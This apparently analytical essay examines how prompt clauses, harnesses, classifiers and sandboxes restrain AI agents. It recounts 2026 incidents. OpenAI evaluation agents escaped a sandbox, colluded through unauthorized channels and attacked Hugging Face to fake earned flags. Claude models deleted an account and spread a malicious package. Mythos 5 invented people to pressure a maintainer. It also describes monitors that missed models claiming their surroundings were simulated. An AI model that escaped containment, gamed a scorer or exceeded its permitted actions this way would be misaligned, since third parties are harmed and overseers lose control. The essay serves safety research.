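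Replacing a deleted clause with neutral text helps because deletion also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, and length and position can matter by themselves. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested equivalent instructions on nine models and found that a longer wording lowered compliance by 6.7 percentage points, while moving the target later lowered it by 18.2. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used filler text in a sycophancy test to separate the effect of asking for a short answer from the effect of adding words to the prompt. Two small models gave in to the user less often when asked for a short answer than when given filler, by 7.5 and 4.4 points, though the 7.5-point difference could easily be chance.

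Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, a tester needs about 2,900 runs of each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 77%. Testing every clause of a 40-clause prompt would take roughly 120,000 runs per model, although giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number. At the usual 5% threshold, those tests would also produce about two false alarms even if none of the clauses mattered.

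Chance variation can also exceed the effect being tested. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, gave a model long descriptions of how historical figures thought and asked it to predict their reactions to events. In 16 cases, he replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant with neutral text of equal length. The average score fell by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. But when he reran the unchanged descriptions, they scored 1.44 points lower than before. Some of that drop was predictable, because he had picked cases where the first score was unusually high. A tester who compared new runs of the altered descriptions with the old baseline scores would have attributed the whole drop to the missing sentence. Rerunning both versions at the same time is therefore important.

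Repeating the work for each model takes a lot of resources, but models differ too much to skip it. Cartagena and Teixeira tested the same system prompt with three endings: a safety reminder, encouragement to use tools, or nothing added. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across the endings by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A clause that makes little difference to one model may be essential for another, so a team that switches to a cheaper model should not rely on results from the old one.

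### Where the procedure breaks down

The puzzle prompt also shows how clauses interact. The instruction to report a smaller number had a visible effect only in the runs without the unit conversion clause, where one of the five answers followed it. Deleting the instruction itself changed nothing, so a tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model was ignoring it.

Redundant clauses can also mask each other's effects. Suppose the shop's prompt also contains a general rule against moving money without the customer's approval. With either line present, the agent makes improper refunds in 1% of test conversations, and with neither it makes them in 25%. A manager who deleted each line separately and saw no effect might then delete both. Gulaya suspects redundancy explains his own null result, because replacing one sentence had no clear effect but giving the model a description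 of the wrong person did.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a clause's effect over every order in which the clauses could be added. Whichever of the shop's two lines is added first cuts improper refunds by 24 points, and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 12. *SkillShapley* (2026) compared Shapley values with one-at-a-time deletion on step-by-step instructions for agents in three tasks. Shapley values were better at identifying the steps whose removal did the most damage. But an exact calculation requires testing every combination of clauses. Five components have 32 combinations, all of which *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested, but 40 have about a trillion. For a long prompt, deleting clauses on the same subject together is more practical.

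Replacing a clause with neutral text keeps the other clauses in place, but it does not show how a clause would behave in another position. The effects of position are often irregular. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models were much more likely to obey the nineteenth constraint in a list than the twentieth. Deleting any earlier constraint would move the twentieth into nineteenth place, and a tester could mistake the resulting improvement for an effect of removing the deleted constraint's content. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose for two models, fell for two and did not clearly change for a fifth, with effects ranging from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 8.7.

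Order can also decide which of two conflicting rules an agent follows. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that kept timing out because its prompt told it to read a file it had no tool to open. Adding an exception at the end of the section fixed two of four cases. The other two worked only after the exception was moved to the top, with explicit wording that gave it priority. An ablation of the first version would have understated how useful the exception could be.

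An instruction's position does not always matter, though. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with an instruction to mark each new function with a comment. He found no detectable effect from the instruction's position, the length of the file or a contradictory instruction in another file. The coding task mattered far more, and compliance differed by 26 points between two tasks. The instruction was very simple, and the evidence is weaker for position than for length and conflict. Still, the results suggest that testers may gain more from varying the tasks than from trying every order of the prompt.

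Ablation's most serious weakness is that it can only find effects that the evaluations measure. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that strong guidance in the early prompt was meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files, and argues that newer models have enough judgment to do without many of these rules. That may be true, and Anthropic has other protections, including a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. But coding evaluations mostly measure whether the agent finishes its tasks correctly, and would probably miss a small increase in dangerous deletions.

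In Willison's (2026) interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu said the team does not have "complete confidence" that a prompt change is an improvement. The team starts with capability evaluations, then adds behavioral tests as users complain about particular habits, such as stopping halfway through a task to ask whether to continue. User complaints are a good way to find annoying habits, but not to find a missing defense against planted emails.

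### How far to trust a company's own account

Postmortems describe harm to real users, so readers don't have to wonder whether the inputs were realistic or whether the model recognized a test. The investigators can also see code and logs that outsiders can't. Willison noticed that xAI's published prompt history does not contain the line about offending people that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior. This fits the company's explanation that old code had added the line, but it also means outsiders cannot check that explanation against the public record.

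Without a control group, it is hard to rule out other causes. On July 6, two days before Grok's worst posts, xAI added a line to its public prompt telling the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI removed this line on the night of July 8. Two possible causes disappeared at about the same time, so comparing Grok before and after cannot separate them. xAI's ablations may have distinguished between them, but the company did not publish the results. It apparently did not consider the public line dangerous by itself, because a week later it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

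Companies also have an interest in how their failures look. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and heard a less flattering account. Three employees said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return each day, and the reporters concluded that these metrics had outweighed the team's concerns. They also found that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback was itself sycophantic. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said as much about "the last couple of" updates.

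Published cases are also a skewed sample. All three of these failures were conspicuous. Companies have little reason to write about failures their users never noticed, and they cannot write about failures they missed themselves. The unnoticed loss of a safeguard is therefore the kind of failure least likely to produce a postmortem, so the small number of published cases is poor evidence that such losses are rare.

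Outsiders can sometimes check parts of a company's postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing right away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit the causes Anthropic later gave. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the brevity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's workaround seemed to improve the results, but it targeted five problems at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of those instructions.

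The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarizes a more systematic test, in which Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts from different dates. By July 11, 2025, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant. The test measured political opinions, not hate speech, so it does not establish which line caused the antisemitic posts. It does show that outsiders can run an ablation if they have the prompts and access to the model. They cannot do the same for GPT-4o's reward signals, because only OpenAI can retrain the model.

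## Tests run with safeguards off that reached real systems

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mean to remove a safeguard in any of those cases. When laboratories test how dangerous a model could be, they remove safeguards on purpose, and they do it routinely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models in such tests had acted against real people or companies.

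### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

All of these tests measured hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs before release, so they want to know the most it can do. OpenAI therefore runs these tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

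Leaving the classifiers on would spoil the measurement. Anthropic later replayed three of its tests through the classifiers that protect its public models, and every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while still processing the instructions. Any one of these classifiers would have ended each test before the model did anything.

That argument does not apply to monitors that only observe, because they don't affect how well a model can hack. Evaluators could keep them running and still get a fair score. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. They covered most of its internal coding agents but not these evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward.

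A test like this is a fault injection experiment, although the evaluators didn't plan it as one. They remove several safeguards at once and let a capable agent run, often for many hours. But they don't predict what the missing safeguards were preventing, and they have no control group with those safeguards in place. They count captured flags, which doesn't measure damage outside the test. They also set no limit on the blast radius, apparently because they expected the sandbox to contain all effects.

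### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public model, played a smaller part. The agents ran without the production system prompt, harness, safety classifiers, chain-of-thought monitors or auto-review, in which another model checks an agent's actions. They still ran in a sandbox with limited network access, and OpenAI's general security alerts were on.

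The agents escaped the sandbox and reached the internet on July 8. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

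Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages through an unauthorized channel and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes their findings. The agents had already worked out how to produce flags by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make the flags appear properly earned. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether flags were properly earned.

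Part of the problem was that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. The unauthorized messages had begun in May, during training, when agents lacked files they needed.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access that was forbidden. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, tightened access and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

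Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, after another internal alert.

### What the hundredfold drop can show

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this propensity "can drop over 100x" when the model has the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This is a removal test in reverse, because OpenAI measured behavior without the harness and prompt first, then restored them.

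The result is surprising because the prompt and harness would not have interfered with measuring ability, which was OpenAI's reason for leaving out the classifiers. The prompt and harness were probably missing only because an evaluation comes with its own instructions and software. If they really do prevent most attacks of this kind, they are a good example of a hidden safety dependency, since nobody would have listed ChatGPT's ordinary prompt among the things protecting Hugging Face.

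OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result cannot show which one mattered. A tester would need to compare four versions: one with neither part, one with only the prompt, one with only the harness, and one with both. One part may account for nearly all of the effect, or each may make up for the loss of the other. The right precautions depend on which is true, because a company that planned to keep the prompt but replace the harness would be safe in only some of these cases.

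The harness could also have changed what the agents were able to do, because it controls which tools a model has and may limit how long the model works on a task. The agents behind the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning, in some cases far more than OpenAI's products allow. If the production harness gave them less time or fewer tools, some of the drop would have occurred because they had less opportunity to misbehave, rather than because they showed more restraint. That would still be a safety benefit, but it would disappear as soon as a customer connected the model to more powerful tools.

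The word "can" also suggests that the drop exceeded a hundredfold in at least one setting and may have been smaller in others. OpenAI's post gives the ratio but not the two rates. A fall from 20% of runs to 0.2% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but by the formula in the first section, the dependency is 19.8 percentage points in the first case and about 1 point in the second.

OpenAI designed the evaluation after learning what had gone wrong. That makes the test relevant, but its baseline comes from a situation that had already produced extreme behavior. OpenAI presumably did new runs of both versions, which would avoid the baseline problem in Gulaya's experiment. But the ratio applies to hacking tasks that are sometimes impossible, and there is little reason to expect the same ratio for an agent that pays refunds.

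Despite these problems, the finding is good evidence that something in the production setup restrains these models. If the typical effect were ten times smaller than the best case, it would still be a tenfold reduction, far larger than most of the prompt effects in the previous section. The finding is poor evidence about which part of the setup restrains the models, or by how much in other work. The production setup also might not have prevented the incident. A hundredfold reduction would still have left 7 of the 700 attacking agents, and because the agents shared what they found, 7 might have been enough.

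### The monitor that would have paged someone

OpenAI also ran its chain-of-thought monitors on records of the incident. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Unlike the hundredfold comparison, this result is based on the actual events, so the realism of the test is not in question.

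But this is the monitor OpenAI has now. The company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior for its review of past runs, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. A monitor can also catch any given incident if it raises enough alarms, so its value depends partly on how often it pages staff over false alarms.

Paging someone on July 9 or 10 might not have stopped the evaluation. The people who investigated the June 27 alert correctly linked it to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that is probably as important as the monitor. Responders must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

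### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by July 24. They later found a fourth. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside company. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. The cyber classifiers and usual monitoring were off, though the models kept their safety training.

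| Model | Effect on real systems | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over another organization's machine and read one person's information | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
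| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | The public package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's internet-facing application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |

None of Anthropic's safeguards appears in the last column, and in the Opus 4.6 run one of them was broken. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task because it could not finish. The abort command failed because Anthropic had set up the harness incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked other people's systems. A working stop command might well have prevented the harm.

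Anthropic's first search for these incidents was incomplete. It covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set from other runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

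The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it still depended on an AI reviewer. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach by late July had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, the incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

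### Putting the missing safeguards back

Anthropic tested whether several safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but they block almost any exercise of this kind. A more informative test used the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent takes it. It would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The classifier is instructed to allow ordinary capture-the-flag work, which may be why it let so much through.

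Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Hiding the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor had caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it, so the monitor flagged nothing when it couldn't see the reasoning.

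OpenAI's result may not carry over to other models. Its monitors did well on agents whose reasoning often openly described hacking. If a model convinces itself that nothing is real, its reasoning looks much more innocent, and a monitor reading it can reach the same wrong conclusion. Two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, would have caught both of Anthropic's cases.

The most useful experiment concerned something that nobody had removed, because it was never there. None of the four prompts told the model which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic took the Opus 4.7 transcript, restarted the model at points after it had found the real company, and changed what it could see:

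- With nothing changed, the model took some action against the company in 69% of reruns.
- With a record showing that the business was real and several years old, it did so in 67%.
- With a notice on the company's system forbidding access, it did so in 23%, nearly always just reading data.
- With a direct instruction that access was prohibited, it never did.

For this model at this stage of the task, the dependency on an explicit prohibition was about 69 percentage points. Evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, because the model had already acknowledged that it was real and assumed the company was part of the exercise. The reruns all start from one transcript that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often a fresh run would go the same way. Mythos 5 was also less responsive. Clearer signs that it was not in a simulation made it more willing to mention possible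 harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own when it recognized a real target. But when researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result had been lucky. Anthropic also said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

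### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of an exercise in late July with seven models. To measure what a capable human attacker could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and, as a trusted partner of the developers, ran the models with their cyber classifiers disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond what the exercise permitted and took action against real people or organizations.

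Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and accounted for 9 of the 10 that reached real systems. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone being careful.

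Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (1 of 35). The same safeguards were missing for both, so the difference suggests that Mythos 5 had less restraint of its own. However, the runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs may therefore contain far fewer than nine separate decisions to misbehave. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

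Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. This probably made the misbehavior worse, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that such an instruction was needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a false belief that its targets were simulated cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

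### The one barrier that was left

In each of these tests, the evaluators relied on a single remaining barrier to prevent harm. OpenAI relied on a sandbox it had tested and validated. Anthropic relied on the absence of an internet connection but did not check that there was none. AISI relied largely on the models' restraint. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

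A barrier can look reliable because other safeguards keep it from being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in a finished product tries to leave its sandbox in one of every 10,000 runs, and that a classifier stops 99 of every 100 attempts. Only one run in a million then tests the sandbox. A company could go a million runs without an escape and learn almost nothing about how strong the sandbox is.

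Now suppose evaluators remove the classifier and the production prompt, and attempts become 100 times as common. An attempt now reaches the sandbox in one of every 100 runs, 10,000 times as often as before. If the sandbox fails once in every 100 attempts, the evaluators should expect an escape about every 10,000 runs, and laboratories run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. The real odds are worse, because when agents share their discoveries, their attempts are not independent. Once one agent has found a way out, the sandbox offers little protection against the rest.

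The Chernobyl disaster of April 26, 1986, also happened during a test with safeguards off. Staff at the nuclear plant were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, until backup generators took over. They had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked one of the signals that would have shut down the reactor automatically. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that disconnecting the cooling system had not affected the accident. Staff still had the emergency shutdown, which inserts the control rods. But the reactor was running at low power with most of its rods withdrawn, and in that state a flaw in their design meant that inserting them briefly increased the reaction. INSAG-7 judged that this may well have been the decisive factor. The test had created almost exactly the conditions in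 which the flaw would matter. Engineers had seen the effect at another plant in 1983, but the common view was that those conditions could never arise.

The parallel with Chernobyl is limited because its reactor had a basic design flaw that made it dangerous outside the test too, and because the AI evaluators had no warning comparable to the 1983 one about the particular weaknesses their agents found. But OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave for weeks before July 8. In both cases, people knew something relevant about the last barrier but did not connect it with the test they were about to run.

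### What the organizations changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, restricted access to the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It also moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes with restricted internet access. Its models now test these barriers continuously with simulated attacks, a planned version of what the agents did by accident in July. To reduce the pressure to cheat, OpenAI is training models to report impossible tasks or stop safely.

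In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The company built a classifier for its evaluations that looks only for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It ignores ordinary hacking inside the exercise, so evaluators can leave it on without distorting the results, which removes much of the reason for running such tests unprotected.

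Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, check that each task has a solution, and state what the model may attack. It asked them to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the internet is unavailable. In these incidents that claim was false, and it gave models a reason to treat real systems as fake. The Opus 4.7 reruns support the change in wording, although the Mythos 5 results suggest that wording alone will not restrain every model.

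AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI also no longer counts a model's restraint as a barrier, because it has adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly (AISI 2026).

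These changes are too recent to have much of a record. Gioino reports that in late September, OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

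## Experiments with deliberately weakened sandboxes

OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their test environments had gaps only after agents had gone through them and reached real companies. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, describes an evaluation that creates such gaps on purpose. Siren gives agents routine work in a weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help them finish. It is the closest thing so far to a controlled safety removal test on an AI agent. Every model gets the same scenarios, and Anthropic also added safeguards and measured how much the agents' behavior changed.

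### How Siren works

Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, using several kinds of isolation, from containers to full virtual machines. In each scenario, an agent gets an ordinary software development or operations task. Bait that would make the task easier, such as a credential, a file or a simulated internet service, sits just outside the sandbox. The prompt never gives the agent permission to leave, but it can add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the combinations came to more than 1,700 fixed scenarios.

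*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the weakened sandboxes run inside a hardened outer one. An agent that leaves the inner sandbox is still contained, which limits the damage it can do in a way that the summer's cyber evaluations did not.

Anthropic distinguishes three measures. Suppose the online shop's refund agent works in a sandbox, and an administrator has left a password for the payment system in a folder the agent should not be able to open.

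- **Reaching outside:** the agent opens the folder, or tries to.
- **Use:** it logs in to the payment system with the password.
- **Misaligned use:** it does so although no reasonable reading of its task allows it, perhaps because its only job was to answer a question about delivery.

The measures can give very different results for the same agent. Instances of reaching outside the sandbox are fairly easy to count. Misaligned use is closer to actual harm, but someone has to judge what the task allowed, and careful people could disagree about some cases.

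### The newer models still look, but seldom take

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards in its released products. The four newer ones, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused outside material in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

The newer models may have reached outside nearly as often as Mythos 5. An agent has to reach outside before it can misuse what it finds, so Mythos 5 must have done so in at least 25.8% of scenarios, which is within the newer models' range. The clearer improvement is in how often the models misused something once they had reached outside. The newer models did so in at most about 8% of those scenarios, which is their highest misuse rate (1.6%) divided by their lowest rate of reaching outside (21%). For Mythos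 5 the figure is at least 26%, and it would be that low only if the model had reached outside in every scenario.

Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training on examples and practice environments involving boundaries may have helped, along with other factors they have not yet identified.

The results also matter for Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Siren ran without product safeguards, so the Mythos 5.2 result is a fair guide to how Fable 5.2 would behave in these scenarios without its safeguards.

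### Why 3.1% and "a third" can both be right

The figures reported when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 looked much lower. In a weakened sandbox, the rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Two weeks later, O'Rahilly and Kaviani wrote that recent Claude models reach outside "in a fifth to a third of cases". A reader who saw both reports might conclude that the models had become ten times worse.

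The lower figures, which Faisal attributes to a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, are for how often a model used material from outside the sandbox. The "fifth to a third" is how often a model reached outside in Siren, whether or not it used anything.

| What the figure counts | Evaluation | Newer models | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside | Siren | 21% to 32% | at least 25.8% (inferred) |
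| Use of outside material | Separate evaluation | 3.1% to 5.1% | 39% |
| Misaligned use | Siren | 0.6% to 1.6% | 25.8% |

The 5.1% is for Sonnet 5.5. The numbers fall in the expected order, with use rarer than reaching outside and more common than misaligned use. But the scenarios differed, so subtracting one row from another would be misleading. For example, the gap between 39% and 25.8% does not mean that about 13% of Mythos 5's runs involved innocent use.

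Some of the coverage did not make this distinction. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported a lower tendency to escape. That is correct if escaping means using what is outside the sandbox. The 3.1% cannot support the claim that the model gets out less often, and Siren shows that Mythos 5.2 still gets out quite often when it has the chance.

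Which measure matters more depends on what the sandbox is for. An agent that opens the wrong folder and closes it again has done little harm if the shop's sandbox exists to stop it from spending money, but opening the folder is already a breach if the sandbox protects customers' medical records.

### Adding safeguards to the weakened sandbox

Anthropic then tested agents that had some other protection in a weakened sandbox. This reverses a removal test by adding a protection instead of taking one away. It resembles OpenAI's comparison with and without its production prompt and harness, but Anthropic separated the parts further.

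Anthropic added text to the system prompt that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundaries. One rule told the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". The added text made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. According to 杨, the four newer models fell from 21% or more to about 2% or less. That is a reduction of at least about 90% for each, so the 68% must belong to one of the older Mythos models. Anthropic added the description and the rules together, so the result does not show whether the agents needed the description, the rules or both.

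Without a tool for reporting weaknesses, an agent that finds a gap in its sandbox and can't finish its task may seem to have only two choices, to exploit the gap or give up. Giving agents such a tool reduced how often they reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. That range is so wide that a team adding the tool to its own agent could not predict how much it would help.

Auto mode, the Claude Code classifier from the previous section, **checks actions before they run**. Anthropic introduced it because people had stopped paying attention to approval requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of them. Anthropic tested auto mode by replaying recorded cases of misaligned use. In 96% to 100% of these cases, it would have blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material, according to Cross (2026),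 in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*.

That is much better than auto mode's earlier results. Anthropic put auto mode's catch rate for overeager actions at roughly 83% in May 2026, and auto mode did worse in the replays of the summer's hacking incidents. The replays were a harder test, because reading someone else's credential stands out much less in a hacking exercise than in a routine maintenance task. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, and classifiers usually do best on the kind of case they were tuned on.

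Some of the 96% to 100% figures may also come from very few cases. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, a model with a misuse rate of 0.6% produced only about ten cases to replay. Even with all ten caught, the true catch rate could still be around 75%. Mythos 5 would have produced about 440 cases, so its result is much more reliable. A replay also ends at the blocked command, so it cannot show whether the agent would have given up or tried something else.

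### Do the effects add up?

With all three mitigations in place, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models. For Mythos 5, it fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, or about two scenarios in 1,700.

The separate effects cannot add up to the combined effect. For example, a newer model might reach outside in 30% of scenarios. If the rules alone cut that by 28 points, to 2%, and the reporting tool alone cut it by 15 points, the separate cuts would total 43 points, which is more than the original 30. With the rules in place, the tool could remove at most the remaining 2 points.

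The rules and the reporting tool overlap. One of the six rules is that the agent should stop and speak up when it lacks something, and the tool gives it a convenient way to do so, so either may produce much the same behavior. Testers who added the tool last would find it almost useless and might delete it to simplify the product. If somebody later dropped the rules to shorten the prompt, the tool would have prevented most of the damage if they had kept it. The shop would have the same masking problem with two redundant lines in its prompt.

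Testing the system with no mitigations, with each of the three alone and with all three together is enough to show that their effects overlap. To measure how much each one adds to the other two, a tester also needs results for the three pairs, which makes eight combinations in total. If the rules and the reporting tool together already brought misaligned use to zero, auto mode would add nothing measurable in these scenarios, though it might still be worth keeping for cases where the model ignores the rules.

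The combined result also mixes two kinds of success. Rules and a reporting tool change what the agent tries to do, while auto mode can block an action the agent has already decided to take. An agent that never tries and an agent that tries but is blocked may both add nothing to the rate of misaligned use, but the second would be dangerous if auto mode broke.

### How much depends on the wall, and how much on being told

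An agent in a sound sandbox cannot use the bait, so the rate of misaligned use in a weakened sandbox directly estimates how much the agent's safe behavior depended on the sandbox. By the formula in the first section, that dependency was about 26 percentage points for Mythos 5 and about 1 point for the newer models. A company that ran Mythos 5 in a sound sandbox would not have seen this difference, because the agent would have looked as well behaved as Mythos 5.2.

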